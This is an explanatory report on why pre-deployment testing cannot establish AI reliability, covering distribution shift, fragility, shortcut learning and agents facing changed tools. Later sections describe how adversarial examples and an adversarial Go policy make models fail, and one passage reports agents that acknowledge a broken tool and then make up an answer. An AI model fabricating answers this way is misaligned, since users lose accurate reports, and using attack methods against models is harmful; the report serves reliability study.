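# Openness, fragility and uncertainty in AI systems, and what they mean for reliable deployment

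## What the description says and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems get much of their behaviour from patterns in data, whereas older software got it from rules that programmers wrote. Engineers deciding how far to rely on AI systems often call them open, fragile and uncertain. Openness means that the systems meet conditions nobody listed in advance, fragility means that small changes can make them fail, and uncertainty means that the people who run them cannot always tell when an output is wrong. Autonomy and knowledge evolution are often added to the list. Autonomy lets an error take effect before anyone has looked at it. Knowledge evolution is the change over time in what a system has learned and in the facts it ought to reflect. Together, these five properties support the conclusion that tests before release cannot by themselves show that a system will work reliably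 afterwards.

### Models, systems and the data they meet

A model is the part of an AI system that learns. It is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph or a question into an output such as a label or a paragraph of text. People rarely use a model on its own. Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that companies deploy a larger system, in which the model draws on stored data and memory, runs inside other software, calls tools, works under human supervision and connects to further systems. "AI system" in this sense means the model, its permissions, and everything and everyone it works with. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a sequence of its own actions, such as calling tools or changing files.

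The distinction matters because a system can fail while every part of it seems to work. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant whose search component retrieves an outdated repair procedure. The language model, which generates the assistant's text, presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. A test of the language model alone would probably have found no fault.

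Developers first train the model by running a procedure that adjusts its parameters until its outputs fit a collection of examples, the training set. They then test it on examples they held back, the test set. *复杂智能系统维护性技术要求* (2025), a standard on maintaining "complex intelligent systems" from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), calls for developers to keep the two sets free of shared samples and to use the test set for final evaluation, never for training or tuning. For time-ordered data, it also calls for separating the sets in time, so that no information about the future leaks into training. After release, the model performs inference, producing outputs from users' inputs while its parameters normally stay fixed.

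Drawing a conclusion about those later inputs from a test score requires an assumption. If the test cases, each an input with its right answer, are independent draws from a probability distribution P, the share the model gets right is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on all cases from P. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test cases. If the model gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the developer can be fairly confident that the true accuracy is between 93.6% and 96.4%.

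That interval applies only to P. Suppose the test set held two kinds of case, routine ones (90% of the total, with the model right 99% of the time) and unusual ones (10%, with the model right 59% of the time). The average accuracy is 95%. If unusual cases make up 40% of what users bring after release, accuracy drops to 83%, even though the model handles each kind of case as well as before. Statisticians call this difference between the test data and the data in use a distribution shift. This one is mild, since the developer could have calculated the new accuracy from the old results. If users brought a kind of case that never appeared in the test set, the developer would have no accuracy figure for it to work from.

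CICC defines generalisation as a model's ability to maintain its expected performance on new samples, assuming their distribution is the same as, or close to, that of the training data. It does not quantify how close the distributions must be. It defines robustness separately as the ability to maintain function or performance under disturbance, noise or distribution shift, so showing that a model generalises does not show that it is robust.

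### What engineers mean by reliability

Pan and colleagues call a system reliable if it does its intended job dependably, for a length of time and under conditions specified in the claim of reliability, and if there is clear evidence that it does. The definition comes from the engineering of machines, where R(t) is the probability that a device works without failure up to time t. Average accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) doesn't specify a length of time or conditions, and in the paper's terms it measures capability.

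A reliability claim therefore needs three things, and the first is a definition of failure. Pan and colleagues count wrong outcomes as failures, and also unacceptable ways of reaching an outcome, such as unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. For systems that generate chains of reasoning, they also count a right answer as a failure if it rests on invented premises, and they count it as a success when the system detects a gap in the support for its answer and hands the case to a person. These choices change the failure count. If the maintenance assistant takes 100 questions, answers 90 correctly, refers 6 to a person for good reason and gets 4 wrong, its accuracy is 90% but it has only 4 failures. If 5 of the 90 correct answers cite procedures that do not exist, it has 9 failures.

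The second part of the description is the operating envelope, which covers the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools, the amount of drift the operator foresees and any attacks the system should withstand. For the maintenance assistant, it might read "qualified technicians, these four aircraft types, the current manuals, questions in English", and any claim about the assistant would apply only under those conditions.

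The third is evidence, which comes from tests before deployment and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. Pan and colleagues hold that it stays valid only while the conditions in the envelope remain materially unchanged. They want any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow recorded and the affected parts tested again. They also want a denominator, such as miles driven, hours of work or tool calls, because a failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how much the system did. In their opening examples, a Deloitte Australia report for the government cited works that do not exist, and Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. These cases show that such failures happen in live use, but not how often.

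### Where the description comes from

Software engineers had worked out much of this description before chatbots were common. Conventional testing compares a program's output with the correct output, but knowing the correct output can be difficult, a long-standing issue called the "oracle problem". *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (2021) notes that this problem grows sharply once testing moves into live environments with diverse settings. The paper also points out that engineers accept AI-based systems as inherently "defective", because such systems normally operate within some range of accuracy, and that test methods for deterministic software need adapting before they can be used on probabilistic behaviour. Regression testing, in which developers check that a new version has not broken what worked before, requires distinct versions to compare, and a system that keeps learning while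 it runs may not have any.

Robotics came to openness in a different way. In *AI Robots and Humanoid AI*, Cao (2024) describes a move from hand engineering for one specific task to "open-task" applications, and from predefined, rule-driven behaviour to behaviour that the machine learns in real time. On this account, exposure to new conditions and continued learning are parts of the same change in design. In a set of lecture slides, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis similarly says that autonomous systems have to handle knowledge, manage changing and possibly conflicting goals, and cope with complex, unpredictable physical environments.

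*Evolve the Model Universe of a System Universe*, a short paper by two software engineers, comes closest to the full list. Yue and Ali (2023) trace unforeseen situations to four factors: uncertainty in physical environments and networks, the probabilistic and untraceable inner workings of machine learning, operating environments unknown at design time, and the system's own lifelong learning. They include autonomous decision-making in their definition of an intelligent system, so only fragility is missing. They also conclude that testing before deployment is insufficient, because nobody can know all the critical situations the system will meet. But this is a vision paper, which uses the claim as motivation and reports no experiment to support it.

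These ideas appear in an official definition in Chinese engineering literature. CICC defines a complex intelligent system as one that uses machine learning to carry out tasks in uncertain, open environments, with people, machines, surroundings and management working together. It counts the system's evolution over its whole life cycle among the sources of complexity. The definition cites an earlier CICC standard on the reliability of such systems, *复杂智能系统可靠性技术要求* (2025).

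*人工智能韧性研究现状及展望* (李, 胥 and colleagues, 2026), a review in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal, addresses the same problems but focuses on the remedy, resilience. It divides resilience into four dimensions: robustness (stable and accurate output under disturbance), defensibility (resistance to attack), recoverability (a quick return to normal after a failure) and evolvability (adaptation to new tasks and threats). This is a broad use of the word. Many engineers use "resilience" only for recovery after a loss, and *韧性系统工程* (杨, 王 and colleagues), a survey in the same journal, distinguishes resilience from robustness, safety and fault tolerance.

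In their review, 李 and colleagues draw everything a model can do as a space, with a smaller region inside it where the model runs stably. Outside that region but still within the space, the model keeps producing output, but with no assurance that it is accurate. They place "hallucination", the generation of plausible but false statements, in this outer area. The diagram is not a measurement, but it explains how a system can keep running outside the conditions in which it works. 李 and colleagues also see evolution as a strength that engineers should build in. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) grants that adaptation can improve performance but focuses on the risk that models drift from their original behaviour, so that somebody has to keep monitoring and periodically retest them.

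*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) groups the characteristics of agents differently, into autonomy, goal complexity, environmental complexity and adaptability. It identifies the unpredictable environment as the main challenge to reliability in operation. It also suggests that autonomy may not affect reliability directly, but this follows from measuring performance narrowly, as the successful completion of defined tasks. If unauthorised actions also count as failures, as they do for Pan and colleagues, autonomy is harder to leave out.

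A brief search found no text that names openness, fragility, uncertainty, autonomy and knowledge evolution together. An earlier one may exist, but for now the list is best treated as drawn from several literatures that each covered some of the items for different purposes.

### The five properties and the argument they support

Openness is exposure to conditions that can change and that nobody can fully list beforehand, such as new kinds of cases, altered inputs, shifting frequencies or revised goals. *When Openness Fails* (2025) is about openness in another common sense, the public release of models. Fragility, or brittleness, is a large loss of performance from a small change in input or conditions. Uncertainty is the lack of sufficient grounds for confidence in an output. It can come from chance in the thing predicted or from gaps in what the model has learned, including gaps nobody has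 noticed. Autonomy is the degree to which a system's outputs take effect without a person reviewing them first. Knowledge evolution is change over time in the information a system holds or should hold, caused by events in the world, updates by its makers or its own learning.

The argument from these properties to the limits of testing runs as follows.

1. A reliability claim holds only within a stated operating envelope.
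2. Openness means that nobody can list in full the conditions the system will meet, so the envelope is always incomplete.
3. Fragility means that small departures from the tested conditions can cause large failures.
4. Uncertainty means that these failures may go unnoticed.
5. Autonomy lets the errors take effect unchecked.
6. Knowledge evolution makes the evidence lapse, because the system or the facts have changed since the test.

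Therefore tests before deployment cannot establish reliability by themselves.

The first two premises imply that the system will face conditions its testers did not try. Engineers often accept this limitation. They don't test a bridge under every possible combination of lorries, because a load slightly above the tested one makes the bridge bend only slightly more. Under the third premise, they can't assume that a small departure from the tested conditions will have a similarly small effect on an AI system. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which is about military technology, draws the same contrast between mechanical systems, which typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, and AI systems, which can perform extremely well on data like their training set and then falter in an edge case or a new environment.

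A large failure would still do limited harm if someone noticed it and stepped in. Premises 4 and 5 deal with those two safeguards. Suppose a technician phrases a question to the maintenance assistant in an unusual way and the search component fetches the wrong procedure. The answer reads as fluently as a correct one. An experienced technician may still catch the mistake if the assistant only advises, but if the assistant orders the parts and signs off the job itself, the mistake reaches the aircraft before anyone has read the answer.

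The sixth premise leads to the conclusion independently of the others. Even if the testers had covered every condition on the day of release, the manufacturer could revise a manual the following week, and the test results would then be out of date.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) addresses similar problems from the tester's point of view. It finds that agents call several assumptions into question, including that testers can specify the inputs, that evidence stays current and that people can supervise the system. These correspond roughly to premises 2, 6 and 5. It adds an assumption that the numbered argument leaves out, that behaviour is repeatable. If the same system can pass a test once and fail it the next time under the same conditions, a single pass is weak evidence even inside the envelope.

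Premise 1 is true by the definition of reliability. The other five premises are claims about actual systems, and they may apply to some systems more than others. For example, a model that sorts scanned forms for a clerk to check handles a narrow range of inputs with almost no autonomy, while an agent with access to a company's mail, files and payment accounts handles a wide range of inputs with a great deal of autonomy.

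## Openness: conditions that cannot all be listed in advance

The argument's second premise was that nobody can list in full the conditions an AI system will meet. How much this matters depends on what changes. An operator can correct for some changes without collecting new labeled examples, but other changes don't show up in the inputs at all.

### The closed setting and four ways out of it

Most machine learning methods assume what Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment Machine Learning*, calls a close environment, where four things stay the same from training to use: the classes (the possible answers), the features (the information that describes each case), the probability distribution behind the cases, and the measure of the model's performance. In an open environment, any of the four can change.

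Zhou's main example is a system that uses sensors in a forest to detect tree diseases. A new class appears when an insect new to the region brings a disease that isn't among the model's possible answers. The features change when a sensor's battery runs out or the foresters install another. The distribution changes if the developers trained the model on summer readings and the foresters use it all year. The objective changes too. At first the foresters place sensors to get the most accurate picture, but once the accuracy is good enough they care more about saving energy.

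Zhou argues that simulating such changes and training the model on the results works only if someone knows, or can at least estimate, what will change and how. He distinguishes new classes from "zero-shot learning" for the same reason. In zero-shot learning, a model uses a description to recognise a class that was absent from its training data, so somebody must already know that the class exists. Nobody can supply such a description for a disease that is new to everyone.

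### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be the input and y the right answer, and let p be the distribution of the test data and q the distribution of the data in use. The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x)p(y|x) = p(y)p(x|y), where p(y|x) is the probability of y given x. The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors changes between p and q.

- In covariate shift, q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y|x) = p(y|x). Damp days become more common in the forest, but any given set of readings points to the same disease as before.
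- In label shift, q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x|y) = p(x|y). One disease spreads, but each infected tree shows the usual signs.
- In concept shift, q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). A new strain arrives, and readings that used to mean a healthy tree now mean a sick one.

The terms are not quite settled. Zhou describes a "prior probability shift" in which p(y) changes and p(y|x) does not. But p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over all inputs, so this can happen only if p(x) also changes, which makes it a covariate shift by the definitions above. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines label shift as a change in p(y) that leaves p(x|y) the same, and this usually changes p(y|x). During an epidemic, for example, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia, even though pneumonia makes people cough as often as before.

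An operator can correct for covariate shift using new inputs without labels. She estimates the ratio q(x)/p(x) for each kind of input and weights the old labelled cases by it when she retrains the model or recalculates its accuracy. The earlier calculation of a drop from 95% to 83% used this method, with weights of 60/90 for routine cases and 40/10 for unusual ones. The method assumes that p(y|x) has stayed the same and that every kind of input in use also occurred in the old data, since otherwise p(x) would be zero and the ratio undefined.

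The correction for label shift uses the model's outputs and a record of its past mistakes. Lipton and colleagues' method requires that p(x|y) has stayed the same, that the training data contain every class, and that the model's outputs differ enough between classes for a set of equations to have a solution. It does not require the model to be accurate. Concept shift has no general remedy of this kind. If p(x) stays the same, the new inputs look just like the old ones, so only new labels or outside knowledge can show that the right answers have changed.

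Unlabelled data cannot show which type of shift has taken place. A rise in coughing patients, for example, could be caused by cold air or an outbreak of pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues say the task is impossible without assumptions about how the joint distribution changes. They suggest assuming label shift for problems such as diagnosis, where the thing predicted causes the inputs, and covariate shift where the inputs cause the thing predicted. The operator needs knowledge of the subject to choose between them.

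### The same test at a different prevalence

Suppose a screening model flags 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who don't (its specificity). Its developers tested it in a clinic where 20% of patients had the disease, and a hospital now uses it on the general public, where 2% of people have the disease. The results for every 1,000 people are as follows.

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
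|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | about 16% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The model and its accuracy have not changed, but five in six alarms are now false. A doctor who learned in the clinic that about two in three are right would be misled, and someone monitoring only accuracy would not notice the problem.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity carry over from the clinic to the public, and under label shift they do. The model's output depends on the disease only through the input, so if sick people produce the same inputs as before, the model flags the same share of them. The hospital can also use this to estimate prevalence without diagnosing anyone. If π is the share of people with the disease, the share of people flagged is a = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (a − 0.1)/0.8. An alarm rate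 of 11.6% therefore gives a prevalence of 2%. The method of Lipton and colleagues does the same for any number of classes.

The estimate needs a lot of data. With 1,000 people, its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, which is too large to be useful when the true figure is 2%. With 100,000 people, it falls to about 0.13 points. The estimate will also be wrong, with no sign of the error, if the assumption is wrong. For example, if the public has milder cases and the model catches only 70% of them, a true prevalence of 5% produces an alarm rate of 13%, and the formula gives a prevalence of 3.75%.

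### How often data change, and what it costs

*OEBench* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examined how common such changes are in 55 real data streams, on subjects such as air quality, electricity prices and power consumption. Each stream was split into successive windows and checked with automatic detectors. In 80% of the streams, the detectors reported a change of distribution between neighbouring windows in more than 10% of the windows. In 90% of the streams, they flagged over 2% of the records as outliers. In 40% of the streams, more than 5% of the records had missing values.

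Only the missing values can be counted directly, because nobody knows when the distributions in these streams really changed. When the team tested the detectors on artificial data, the drift score rose only from 0.289 to 0.356 as the number of differing blocks in a stream went from 4 to 16. The score can therefore rank streams, but it counts changes poorly. The streams are also not a random sample of the places where people use AI.

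Their experiments are stronger evidence. When they shuffled the records of two streams, which removes drift over time but keeps every record, the models' error fell steadily. In the original order, it jumped at several points. On air-quality data from Beijing, a model trained on windows 1 to 11 had an error of 0.347 on window 12, while one trained only on windows 7 to 11 had an error of 0.299, so including the older data made the predictions worse. A single broken rainfall reading of 999,990, where the normal range is 0 to 100, made a neural network's error grow towards infinity. The team compared ten learning algorithms, and none was best in every case.

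In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 12 datasets, removing features at test time and filling each gap with that feature's average or most common value in the training data. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, lost 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on two-class tasks when 20% of the features were missing and 21.8 points when 40% were. On the same tasks, the model that ranked first with complete data fell to 22nd when 20% of the features were missing, while CatBoost, another tree method, rose from second to first.

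Developers could have foreseen part of this damage, because models lost more accuracy when the removed features correlated more strongly with the right answer (the correlation between the two was 0.74). Some models that seemed robust were less accurate to begin with. One called NODE dropped by only 0.9 points at the 20% level, but it had ranked 22nd before any features were removed. The benchmark does not test added features because these models ignore them. A forester's new sensor would have no effect until someone retrained the model.

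In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, the same group (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested TabPFN v2 under all four of Zhou's changes and compared it with six other models. TabPFN v2 is pretrained on synthetic tables so that it can make predictions on a new table without further training. To simulate new classes, the group left one class at a time out of the training data and measured how well each model's output separated that class from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TabPFN v2 scored between 0.511 and 0.667 on four datasets. Most of the scores were close to chance, and a plain neural network scored higher than TabPFN v2 on two of the four datasets, although the paper calls TabPFN v2 consistently the best.

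TabPFN v2's accuracy on two-class tasks fell from 85.2% to 72.5% when 40% of the features were missing. XGBoost beat it under both covariate shift and concept shift, though by less under covariate shift. To test a change of objective, the team judged the same models by several measures. TabPFN v2 did well on ordinary accuracy but poorly on balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common classes equal weight. A bank that chose it to keep overall mistakes low would have had the wrong model if it later wanted to catch rare frauds.

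The paper concludes that tree-based models remain the best general choice, but the evidence for this is thin. CatBoost's average rank over the four changes is 3.37, close to TabPFN v2's 3.53. The ranks for missing features, which go into these averages, also look doubtful. A random forest (also a tree method) gets by far the best rank there, although CatBoost was more accurate at every level of missing features in classification.

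### Agents whose tools and surroundings change

An agent can meet a change at any step, and an early mistake becomes part of the history that guides its later steps. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an artificial environment with 12 tools for looking up places, phone numbers, distances and ticket prices in Beijing. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, by fine-tuning it on worked examples, and another by reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. Both versions scored almost perfectly when nothing changed.

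The team then altered the requests, the tools, the tools' replies or the whole subject area. The fine-tuned agent's accuracy fell by 50.4 points when a familiar tool kept its name but its new description ruled out the old use, by 45.3 points when a tool's reply directed the agent to a different tool, and by 28.0 points when the tools had to run in the reverse order. When an essential tool broke down and the task became impossible, the agent declined to answer in only 0.2% of cases. The version trained by reinforcement learning did much better with changed descriptions and redirections, but it also did badly when the order was reversed. After a breakdown, it often acknowledged the error in its text and then made up an answer.

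Training on disturbed examples cut the three losses to 4.1, 5.3 and 9.8 points and raised the refusal rate to 99.6%. The team also trained agents on each kind of disturbance separately. An agent trained only on impossible tasks refused 99.2% of them but still lost 38.9 points when a tool's description changed. An agent trained only on altered replies handled redirections well but refused only 1.7% of the impossible tasks. This fits Zhou's reply to the idea of simulating everything, because practice helped mainly with the kinds of change that someone had thought to include. The sizes of these effects may not hold for the much larger models that companies deploy in 2026.

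Benchmarks can hide the problem when their conditions closely resemble those of the training data. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a test for robots, replaces one such evaluation. It adds changes that testers set before the robot starts and others that they trigger while it is working, depending on what has happened so far. Changes that depend on the system's own behaviour are also common outside the laboratory.

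### How deployment changes the data

People respond to a system's decisions, and their responses can change the data the system depends on. The models that predicted Beijing's air quality, by contrast, did not affect the city's weather.

Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who has lived at the same address for at least two years. Of 1,000 past applicants, 500 met this condition and 5% of them defaulted, compared with 20% of the other 500. A test on these records predicts a default rate of 5% among approved applicants. Then applicants learn about the rule, and 200 people from the second group give a relative's address to qualify. Their default rate is still 20%. The lender now approves 700 people, of whom 25 + 40 = 65 default, a rate of 9.3%.

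This is a concept shift, because a stated address no longer means what it did, and the model caused it. No test on past applicants could have measured the effect, since those applicants had no reason to adjust their answers. The distribution in use, q, depends on the model f, so replacing f changes q again. Researchers call this performative prediction. The lender can retrain on the new applications, but applicants may then adapt to the new rule. The process may settle on a model that is accurate for the data it brings about, or it may never settle. Much depends on how easily people can change the input. An address on a form is much easier to alter than a date of birth. People who craft inputs to make a model fail are a separate problem, which belongs under fragility.

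Decisions also affect which outcomes can be observed. The lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so its records won't show whether they have become better risks. In aircraft maintenance, a model may correctly predict that a part is about to fail, but if mechanics replace the part in time, no failure follows and the prediction looks like a false alarm. Retraining on such records would teach the model to stop giving its most useful warnings.

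### Whether large models have made the world nearly closed

Developers train today's language models on a large share of everything people have published. One could therefore object that openness was a problem for small models with narrow training data, and that little of what users bring to a large model is new to it.

This is partly true. The insect that is new to Zhou's forest has probably been described by entomologists elsewhere. For a language model trained on their papers, the disease is a class with a known description, which Zhou considers the easier problem. Broad training also seems to help with lost features. In the TabFSBench tests of Cheng and colleagues, TabLLM, a language model adapted to tables, lost only 6.6 points on two-class tasks with 80% of the features missing, while XGBoost lost 32.8. TabPFN v2, whose main training used only synthetic tables, still slightly outscored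 XGBoost on real two-class tasks with complete features, by 85.2% to 84.2%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, says that large-scale training has generally made models more robust to distribution shifts, but that they remain vulnerable to many of the shifts that occur in live use. It lists very long inputs and conversations of many turns as known difficulties. A model can therefore handle a conversation badly because of its length, even when every topic in it is well documented.

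A model may also fail to act on information in the public record. Economic downturns are among the best-documented events in history. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), language-model agents ran a simulated company for 132 months, and most of the failures came around months 40 to 60, when good conditions turned bad. Before the downturn, the human player had built up more than $150 million in cash, while most of the agents had stayed near their initial $15 million. The only agent with a comparable reserve, $100.2 million, ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model. This is a single simulation, but it is evidence against the idea that training on a wide range of text is enough to make a model act on what that text contains.

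Some facts appear in no public text. Lv and colleagues replaced the names and phone numbers in their database with random strings, so the agent had to use the tools rather than answer from memory. A model is similarly unlikely to have seen a company's stock list or a hospital's patient files. Disease prevalence among this month's patients is also a local fact, and a model with perfect medical knowledge would still misjudge how often its alarms were right if it assumed 20% when the truth was 2%. The lender's applicants changed their answers because the model was in use, so no training set could have contained the new answers. Events after training raise a related difficulty, which falls under knowledge evolution.

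Rare cases are harder to judge, because a huge training set contains many of them and nobody can say which ones are missing. Tests offer little help. If one request in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a test of 1,000 random requests has only about a 10% chance of including one, while a service that handles a million requests a day receives about 100 of them. Zhou points out that when very rare events cause extremely large losses, the average of a sample can be far from the true average. He proposes two standards for open environments: excellent performance on common cases, and an error rate on all others that never exceeds what users can bear. A good average score can support a claim about the common cases, but it cannot show that the error rate on the others stays within that limit.

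## Fragility: large failures from small changes

The argument's third premise was that small departures from tested conditions can cause large failures. Openness would matter less if AI systems got worse gradually instead. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) gives examples from driverless cars, whose vision software can fail when snow covers part of a lane marking or a branch hangs across a road sign. Cummings defines brittleness more broadly, to include any failure to adapt outside a narrow set of assumptions. That would include failures in completely new situations, which this report covers under openness. Here, a change is small if a person who can do the task would handle it without trouble.

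### Inaccuracy, resilience and antifragility

A system can be inaccurate without being fragile. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test cases it gets right, and its robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every change up to a size the tester sets. A model with 60% clean and 58% robust accuracy is inaccurate but hardly fragile, while one with 99% clean and 5% robust accuracy is very fragile.

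Robust accuracy depends on which changes the tester allows, and official definitions tend to leave this open. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, quote an international standard that defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its performance "under any circumstances", which no real system could fully meet. They also found that one standard treats robustness as a part of reliability, while two others treat reliability as a part of robustness. A German specification is more practical because it separates robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to accidental corruption, such as blur, rain or a change in brightness.

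Fragility also differs from a lack of resilience, where resilience means the ability to recover. Suppose a wet floor confuses the sensors of four warehouse robots. The table shows the share of deliveries each robot makes on time.

| | Normal week | Week with a wet floor | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, not resilient | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| Fragile, resilient | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| Robust | 95% | 94% | 95% |
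| Antifragile | 95% | 40% | 98% |

The word "antifragile" comes from the writer Nassim Taleb. *Position* (Jin and Lee, 2025) quotes his explanation: "The resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better." His "resilient" is closer to what engineers call robust. The last robot in the table is both fragile and antifragile, although Taleb presents these as opposites. It loses more than half its performance during the shock, then performs better afterwards than it did before.

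*Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath, 2018) defines fragility, robustness, resilience and antifragility for systems that plan their actions. A plan is fragile if it passes through a state where a hazard can strike and no other plan leads from the aftermath to the goal. It is robust if it avoids every such state, and resilient if a new plan exists wherever a hazard strikes. A system is antifragile if, supposing it is fragile, it eventually becomes robust or resilient. Taken literally, this condition also includes systems that were never fragile, so the definition describes repair more than gain from shocks.

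### Many small changes that add up

Even very simple models can be fragile. For example, suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100 × 100 greyscale image, by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05. It then adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above zero.

If each input with a positive weight rises by 0.01 and each input with a negative weight falls by 0.01, each change raises the score by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and all 10,000 together raise it by 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5. If the changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05. In general, for n weights of size m and changes of size ε, the worst-case movement is εmn and the typical random movement is about εm√n. The worst case is therefore √n times larger, or 100 times here.

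If the model turns its score s into a probability with the usual formula 1/(1 + e^−s), a movement of 5, from −2.5 to 2.5, raises the probability of "yes" from 8% to 92%. Random noise would need to be 50 times its typical size to bring a score of −2.5 up to zero, so a tester who added random noise to the images would never see this failure.

The altered image is an adversarial example if the model now gets it wrong but the right answer hasn't changed. For linear models like this one, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that such examples exist when an input lies closer to the model's boundary between the classes than to the true one.

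Researchers first described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then proposed the sum above as the explanation. The paper tested this on a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits. A neural network got 89.4% of such altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training similar networks on random noise left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, as one would expect if random changes cancel out. Training on adversarial examples cut the error rate to 17.9%.

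The linear account is incomplete for deep networks, whose output is not a simple weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version did not share a region in which the network behaves linearly, and that the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, though small effects could still add up across many regions with similar slopes. Some attacks also change only a few inputs, rather than making small changes to many. Cummings cites work in which altering a single pixel was enough, and *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that changing a few inputs will suffice whenever a network divides a space with very many dimensions into a limited number of classes.

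In both accounts, the number of inputs matters. *Robustness of deep neural networks in engineering systems* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese review, reaches a similar conclusion from later theory, but adds that whether a robust model can exist depends on how tightly the real data cluster in a small part of the input space.

### Shortcuts that work in training

A model can also fail after one visible change that has nothing to do with the task. Suppose a workshop trains a model to spot cracked aircraft parts in photographs. Half the parts are cracked, and mechanics happen to photograph 95% of the cracked parts on a red bench and 95% of the sound ones on a grey bench. A rule based on visible cracks is right 90% of the time, because some cracks are faint. A rule based only on the bench colour is right 95% of the time, so training will tend to favour it. The test photographs come from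 the same workshop, so the bench rule scores higher on them too. Then someone paints the red bench grey. The bench rule now classifies every part as sound, so it misses every crack and its accuracy drops to 50%.

The bench is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, and they point to related behaviour in animals and students. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) says that common shortcuts in image recognition include the background and an object's texture, and that collecting more data does not help much if the new data have the same bias. For example, another thousand photographs from the same workshop would only reinforce the model's reliance on the bench.

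Shortcuts may also explain some adversarial examples. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, see signs of shortcuts in both adversarial weakness and failures under distribution shift. Jin and colleagues describe how standard training rewards any feature that raises accuracy, including faint pixel patterns that people can't see. An attacker who alters those patterns removes evidence the model was using, but a person sees no change.

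### Models that tie on the test

The bench rule was chosen because it scored higher. In other cases, a good model and a bad one score the same. Suppose a model estimates an engine's temperature from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, which were identical throughout training and testing. Any estimate w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then gives the same answer on every test case. In use, the second sensor develops a fault and reads 10 degrees too high.

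- With weights 1 and 0, the estimate doesn't change.
- With weights 0.5 and 0.5, it is 5 degrees too high.
- With weights 5 and −4, it is 40 degrees too low.

Only the last model is fragile, and no test score could have shown this. The problem is called underspecification, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a threat to the credibility of machine learning. Deloitte's *Ensuring Reliable AI in Real World Situations* warns that it can make models behave erratically even when the data and the training procedure stay the same. Two runs that differ only in their random starting values could produce the first model and the last. A developer who suspects the problem can disturb one sensor and see which candidate models fail, but she first has to think of that disturbance.

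### The Go programs

The best-known evidence that a system can be very good at its task and still be fragile comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

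An initial adversary won 99.9% of games against the Go program KataGo when KataGo played without search (looking ahead). It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Researchers then added a rule against early passing, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

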